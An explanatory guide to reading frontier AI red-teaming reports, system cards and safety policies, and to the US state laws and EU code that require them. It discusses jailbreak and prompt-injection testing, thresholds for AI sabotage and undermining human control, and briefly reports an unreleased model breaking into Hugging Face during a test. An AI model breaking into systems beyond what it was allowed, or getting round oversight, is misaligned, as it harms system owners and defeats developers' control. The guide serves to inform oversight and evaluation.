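# Red-teaming reports, system cards and risk management policies: how to read them and how far they show whether a frontier AI model was tested well

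## What the three kinds of document are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a model, its developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and they publish part of what they find. Few outsiders can repeat these tests. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) describes a "large information asymmetry" between developers and those who oversee or use their systems. Outsiders who want to judge the testing therefore rely mostly on the companies' own documents, which come in three kinds.

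A risk management policy is a company's standing document on severe risks and isn't specific to any one model. In it, the company states before the test results are in what would count as too dangerous and how it would respond, such as by adding protections or delaying a release. Many companies call this document a "frontier safety framework". Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework.

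A red-teaming report describes how people or programs deliberately tried to make a model fail, misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability, and what they found. It is often part of a larger document. For example, OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, includes the key findings of expert red-teamers as one of several parts.

A company publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card summarizes the tests and protections, but its main purpose is to explain what the company concluded about the model and why it released it. Some companies call this document a "model card" or "model report".

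### The basic terms

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone with the tasks and the model can get a comparable number. Once every recent model scores near the top, a benchmark no longer tells them apart. This is called saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped two older tests because they had become saturated. Both measured prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

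Red-teaming has no fixed set of tasks. For GPT-4, OpenAI took its definition from earlier work, which describes "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A test can combine red-teaming with benchmarking. For Astra, OpenAI reused prompts that its attacker programs had written against earlier models as a fixed test. The result shows how well Astra resists those attacks. It is weaker evidence of how well Astra resists an attacker who reads its answers and adjusts, and OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers who do this.

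An uplift study is an experiment in which one group of people works with the model and another has only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between their results. This addresses the concern behind most policies more directly than a benchmark does, since a model can answer exam questions about virology without making anyone better at laboratory work.

Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it left the base model (the model before it was trained to follow instructions) out of its comparison because expert testers struggled to draw out the behaviour they were looking for. That difficulty was not evidence that the base model lacked the knowledge. The UK government recommended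 that companies let outside evaluators train a model further and give them a version without its safety measures, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

The number of attempts can greatly affect a reported jailbreak success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 5% for one attempt and about 54% for fifteen. Real attempts are not independent, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

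A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger protections. One of the biology thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

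The protections themselves are called safeguards: training a model to refuse, separate programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers, limits on who gets access, monitoring for abuse, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). What a test result means depends on whether testers had the safeguards switched on. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests of Astra left out the classifiers that protect it in public use, so they measured only one layer of the protection a user would meet.

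### How the documents depend on one another

Suppose a company's policy requires a test in which volunteers with a biology degree plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, some using the model and others with only a search engine. Under the policy, if those using the model score at least 1.5 times as high as the others, the company will not release it until it has a filter that blocks such help and testers have attacked the filter.

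In the company's study, the group with the model averages 62 points out of 100 and the group with the search engine averages 38. The ratio is about 1.63, so the model has crossed the threshold. The company builds the filter and hires eight people to break it. They find two jailbreaks in three weeks. The company fixes both, and the testers fail to get around the fixes in another week of testing. The company then writes in the system card that the model crossed the biology threshold, that the filter is adequate, and that the company is releasing the model.

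Without the policy, 62 against 38 would have no set consequence, and the company could decide after seeing the result whether to call it alarming or reassuring. Without an account of the red-teaming, a reader could not tell whether "adequate" rested on a month's work by specialists or an afternoon's work by staff. Without the system card, an outsider would know the rule and the attacks, but not whether the company had applied the rule or whether it had released the same model it tested. The tested and released models can differ in practice. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4, for example, draws on tests of both the launch version and several similar earlier versions.

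Real cards show the same links. In the 2025 card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, had reviewed the test results and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This is an inability claim, which argues that a model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous ability. For Astra, OpenAI made a safeguard claim instead. It found that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and justified the release by citing strengthened protections. Readers need to look up "High" and "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework to make much sense of either claim.

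Real thresholds are rarely as precise as the invented one. The UK government suggested in 2023 that companies tie each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It also conceded that, because the science of evaluation was young, tests were unlikely to be reliable enough to detect every risk. Three years later Anthropic wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That may well be an honest account of the science, but it means that Anthropic makes much of the judgment in documents it writes after seeing the results, instead of committing itself in advance in the policy.

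### Where they came from

The system card is the oldest of the three, and it began as a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record of who built it, its intended uses, the uses it was unfit for, the data behind the tests, and the results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. One of their worries was commercial face recognition, which made more errors on darker-skinned women, a fault discovered only after the systems were in use. Their two worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

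A format built for a smile detector suits a general-purpose model badly, because such a model has no short list of intended uses to test against. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, ran to about 60 pages. It first describes the dangers OpenAI saw in the model, from convincing but subtly false text to better advice on illicit acts, and then the steps OpenAI took to prepare for release. OpenAI said that the document drew on earlier model cards and system cards, and that it often analysed the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring, as well as the model. It had engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe for risks. From the start, then, one document contained both attack findings and a case for release, though there was not yet a published policy to measure them against.

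Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its risk management policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The commitments covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company credited the idea for the policy to the Alignment Research Center, a research group that had tested GPT-4 before its release. To explain its reasoning, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous power that nobody had designed, such as a rocket boost. A carmaker would then need to check for new powers often and have a procedure ready in case it found one.

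*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a post on the policy's third version, describes its promises as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", meaning that if a model passes a given threshold, certain safeguards must be in place. In the original version, the company promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The current version is looser, because Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

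Other companies followed, partly under government pressure. The UK asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, leading developers agreed to voluntary commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and more joined later. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, signatories must publish a safety framework, define explicit thresholds for "intolerable" risks, and not develop or deploy models that exceed them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks for binding rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

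### Documents that do not fit neatly

Titles are a poor guide to what a document contains. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda to system cards and a "model card" for an image classifier together, and one addendum to the Astra card concerns a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The Astra card has also changed since its release on 3 September 2026. By the end of that month, OpenAI had corrected its scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfigured test, rewritten parts of the section on the model's behaviour, and added appendices on two more models and a product. It is safer to sort a document, or a passage in one, by whether it gives the company's rule, the testers' findings or the company's conclusion.

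A periodic risk report belongs with the system cards rather than the policies, because it sets no new rules and extends the concluding half of a system card from one model to many. Anthropic published its first in February 2026, with about 100 pages on how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given their abilities and the measures in place. Anthropic's policy requires a report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. A model released between reports still needs its own argument, and Anthropic promises a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

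OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test scores, is also system-card material, but it gives no reasons for releasing a model. It reports results for disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. OpenAI kept these results up to date after launch, which does not always happen with a system card. It described the scores as a subset and a snapshot, for use alongside the system cards. None of the four categories measures whether a model could help to build a weapon, so a model could score well on all of them and still have crossed a biology threshold.

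Sometimes a company publishes its safety case separately from the system card. OpenAI published the opening section of the Astra card as a separate post, and a reader who found only the post would have the conclusions without most of the evidence. Another company might put the technical facts in a "model card" and the case for release in a separate safety report. The safety report would then serve as the system card for anyone judging the release, and the absence of safety tests from the model card would not prove that none were run.

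An outside tester's findings are red-teaming evidence even when they appear in a system card. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran 1,810 selected prompt-injection attacks on Astra with its safeguards enabled. OpenAI reported that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can ask the same questions about these figures as about a separate report, including who chose the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and which version they faced. Gray Swan's involvement makes the figures more credible than those from a purely internal test. But OpenAI wrote the card, and a reader cannot tell from it alone what else Gray Swan found.

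## Which documents to expect, and who must publish them

For years companies published these documents voluntarily, and failing to publish one was at worst a broken promise. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require some of them, and the European Union has a code of practice that most large developers follow. A reader who knows these rules can tell whether a missing document is late, went only to a regulator, or was never required.

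### California's SB 53

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm reads the state laws as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

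An outsider often can't confirm that a model is over the threshold, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether people outside a company can verify who is covered.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a risk management policy. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, what protections it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't dictate what the approach must be. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside testers, but no clause obliges it to hire any. The company must review the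 framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A reader who notices that a threshold has changed should therefore be able to find the company's reason.

The second public document is a transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report.

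The law limits what a reader can demand from that card in two ways. First, the company explains in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so an updated model without a new card may be lawful. Second, the required summaries concern only catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A card that omits bias or bad medical advice therefore doesn't break this law, though it may be a poor card.

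Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This makes redactions fairly easy to spot, but omissions are harder to detect because the law requires only summaries. A company that writes "we assessed biological risk and the model fell below our threshold" has arguably summarized its result without redacting anything.

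Some reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public. A large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report the incident to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated incident data.

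The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential, though an earlier version had required companies to publish them. As a result, a company can use a very capable model internally for months without having to publish a document specifically about it.

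SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only large frontier developers face a penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and also applies if they fail to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with their own framework. For a company large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The bill originally allowed $10 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

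### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that lawmakers took up the following month. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires the same public documents in almost the same wording, so a company can use one framework and one system card for both states. However, New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. A regulator might use New York's wording to reject a vague framework, but nobody has tested this yet.

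New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that one has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and stay confidential, as do the summaries of risk from internal use. A false statement by a large developer can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the same exception for good faith.

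The act also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Operating without one costs $1,000 a day. The statement doesn't cover safety testing, but the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. That list will help show which companies the act covers, because a company that files has effectively conceded that it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. The office may also consider requiring companies to publish more than the act does.

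These state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state rules with federal legislation.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois added a requirement for independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. It covers the same companies as the other two laws and has the same penalties and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York's. Companies must also provide the summaries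 in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare many releases.

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the outcome. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

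The audit checks compliance. The auditor does not have to rerun any test or decide whether a model is safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report. The audit is useful to outsiders because the auditor can see material they cannot. In the version of the bill that the Senate passed, the auditor can see the unredacted originals of everything the company published, along with other material it reasonably needs. It could notice, for example, that a company promised a test in its framework and never ran it. The company may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive only the redacted report, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see the whole record.

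### The EU Code of Practice

The EU system gives the regulator more information than the American laws do, but guarantees the public less. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold. The voluntary Code of Practice offers a way to meet those duties. The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only this chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

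The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents from each signatory. The first is a safety and security framework, which the company sends to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The second is a model report for each covered model, in which the company describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, documents how it assessed and reduced them, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. The office receives both documents without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

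The public is entitled to much less. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and insofar as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies may remove material that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code sets no fixed date for publication. A European model report missing from a company's website may be on file in Brussels, so its absence is weak evidence about the testing. California's rule gives readers a firmer test because it requires companies to make the card public on the day of release.

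The EU's penalties are stricter than California's. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches that include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those already on the market.

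### An alleged breach

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having reached the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that at this level the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

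OpenAI disagreed and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

The dispute is about how to read a document that OpenAI wrote, and such disputes are likely to be common under a law that holds companies to their own policies. SB 53 makes a good-faith exception for what a company says about catastrophic risk and its compliance, but not for a failure to follow its framework. If OpenAI misread its own policy honestly and reasonably, it would have a defence for having claimed compliance, but it could still owe a penalty for the release. A clearer framework would have made the case easier to decide either way, so the law also gives companies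 some incentive to write vague ones.

The watchdog's claim is an allegation, not a finding, and the Attorney General had brought no case over the model when Fortune reported the complaint. A lawsuit would normally be public, but an investigation might not be, so the absence of news doesn't mean that the state has accepted OpenAI's reading.

### How often documents are missing or late

Several well-known cases of late or missing documents predate these laws. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had said the card wasn't out yet because the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

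These excuses would be harder to defend for a model that SB 53 covers. Under that law, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. The only exception is for access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, such as a trial by hired testers. An "experimental" model that any subscriber can use for ordinary work would probably not fall under that exception. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on how much computing was used to train it, not on how the company ranks it against its other products. GPT-4.1 might still have fallen below the law's computing threshold, which an outsider could not have checked.

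OpenAI's practice has changed since then. It published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it began to release the model. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have published safety reports or cards for some major launches, but this doesn't show that they did so for every launch, or how many were on time. The signs are worse for xAI. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's nonprofit grading of AI companies, dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The index covers much more than publication, so a low grade doesn't prove that a particular card is missing.

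The largest count of missing results concerns Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model, such as a rate of harmful answers or a test of resistance to jailbreaks. It found them for 31 releases, or 3.6%, The Indian Express reported. Only nine of those had results at or before launch. For 813 releases it found no safety disclosure. The remaining 13 apparently had some disclosure that fell short of a result, since SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a model had been trained or evaluated for safety.

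The 3.6% is easy to misread. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, the total combines 741 product models with 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly, published the results and also released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%, while a company that released one model and published a single weak test would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, partly because companies name and count versions differently. Companies may also have run tests they never published.

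SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. Comparing the 3.6% figure, which covers all Chinese releases, with the cards for a few American flagship models would exaggerate the gap. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful to a reader who wants evidence about severe risks, and it doesn't depend on how many small versions a company releases.

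DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also had no public safety framework, according to the index's December 2025 edition, as reported in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Most of these omissions break no Chinese law. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on what a model can do. The index's reviewers did give Chinese companies credit for China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The American state laws could apply to a Chinese company that offers a model in those states, but only if the model and the company's revenue exceed the thresholds. Many of the 857 releases also came out before any of those laws took effect.

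### What should exist, and when

The table covers large frontier developers in the American states and companies that have signed the EU code's safety chapter.

| Document | Duty | Audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management policy | California, New York, Illinois | Public | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027, Illinois from January 2028; material changes within 30 days |
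| Transparency report, usually the system card | California, New York, Illinois | Public | At or before release; California since January 2026, the others from January 2027 |
| Independent audit report | Illinois | Public and state officials, with redactions | Yearly audits from 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt |
| Summary of risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | Regulator only | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
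| Critical incident report | California, New York, Illinois | Regulator; public sees only anonymized totals | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| EU safety framework | EU code | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Within five business days of confirmation |
| EU model report | EU code | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | By market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

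## Reading a risk management policy

A policy shows what a company has committed to before it sees a model's test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies are similar enough that a reader can go through any of them in the same order: the risks covered, the thresholds, the tests, the safeguards, who decides, what the company publishes, and how it can change the policy.

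Policies change often, so the version matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from 17 April. Neither company appears to have issued a newer one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, from April 2025, but OpenAI is replacing it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI no longer thought the document fit the systems it was building. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new framework in its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so version 2 was probably still in force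 in December.

### Risks and thresholds

A company's risk management policy contains commitments only about the dangers it covers. The table summarizes the three companies' thresholds.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds; at a higher level, replacing scarce world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | "High" and "Critical" levels | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; also covers radiological and nuclear weapons |
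| Cyberattacks | No threshold | "High" and "Critical" levels | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all of the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | "High" and "Critical" levels for AI self-improvement | Substantially accelerating AI progress; at a higher level, replacing any team of AI researchers at Google |
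| Misaligned AI | Plausible ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No separate category | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control |

A company with a blank in the table may still address that risk elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said it would handle manipulation through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. A year later OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explained that the new document shows how its practices fit laws such as California's, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anyone checking what OpenAI has promised about manipulation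 therefore needs to read both frameworks.

Google DeepMind also sets lower "tracked" levels for some risks and "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. An alert threshold is meant to flag a model that might cross a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the threshold, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. However, if the company decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may simply move the alert threshold. A reader who learns that a model reached an alert threshold should check whether the company drew up a response or moved the threshold.

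### Tests and safeguards

Google DeepMind's policy requires a full assessment before the company first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Later versions need another assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the company believes the change could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. The company can also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a critical level.

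Anthropic's policy used to be more specific about testing than it is now. The original version required evaluations every three months and set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months (or a fourfold increase in effective computing power) and dropped the 1% rule. It also replaced tests named in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or go out of date. The current policy sets a schedule for risk reports, and the company chooses which tests go into them.

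The old rules set a fixed interval for testing, which let outsiders identify a late test. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's page of updates to the policy, lists the ways the company fell short in the first year. One set of evaluations was three days late, which nobody could have found if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval partly to avoid rushed tests. That is a reasonable defence, since a three-day delay is worth accepting if it produces a better test.

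Anthropic's policy on safeguards is easy to misread because the company's own plans and its recommendations to the industry are in neighbouring columns of one table. For models that could help a well-funded team develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly level 4 on a scale of how well a company protects its model weights, developed by the research organisation RAND. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for the lower biology threshold, applied to more kinds of request. Quoting the industry recommendation as Anthropic's promise would considerably overstate the company's commitment.

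Google DeepMind recommends RAND-based security levels too, from a strengthened level 2 for the misuse thresholds to level 4 for fully automated AI research. It may accept less if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the framework's structure but objected that its sections on safeguards generally didn't say how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. A company could therefore satisfy the rule with a filter it had barely tested.

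### Decisions, publication and changes

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether development or release can go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Google DeepMind leaves such decisions to "the appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell who makes them. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results.

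The policies also differ in what they promise to disclose and to whom. Anthropic must publish its risk reports, disclose every redaction and give the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. Google DeepMind makes a weaker promise. It "aims" to inform government authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and the company itself decides whether those conditions are met.

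All three companies can rewrite their policies. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the date it takes effect and log the differences. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were minor, but two revised the AI research threshold and another revised the novel weapons threshold. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. A claim that a model "did not cross the threshold" therefore needs the policy's version number or date, and readers should compare that version's wording with the previous version's.

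### Turning sentences into checkable commitments

To check a threshold, a reader needs to know what result would show that a model has crossed it, who would declare this, what the company must then do, and by when. Policies rarely give all four in one place. Working them out for one threshold from each company shows which of them are left to judgment.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the most numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if the rate of AI progress doubles, automated research plausibly contributed a lot to the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely to follow. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

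Anthropic explains doubling with an example in which, in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would fall far short. The July revision also specified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

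The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would approve the report that declares the threshold crossed. Such reports are due every three to six months. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, so a slow internal debate would not breach the deadline. Crossing the threshold also triggers an outside review if the public report leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The policy's planned protections at this level include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, but the policy itself sets no completion date.

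According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security flaws and work out attacks on "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human direction. A high score on practice puzzles would not show this. Working attacks on previously unknown flaws in several hardened systems, with logs showing that nobody steered the model, would be much stronger evidence, though people could still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

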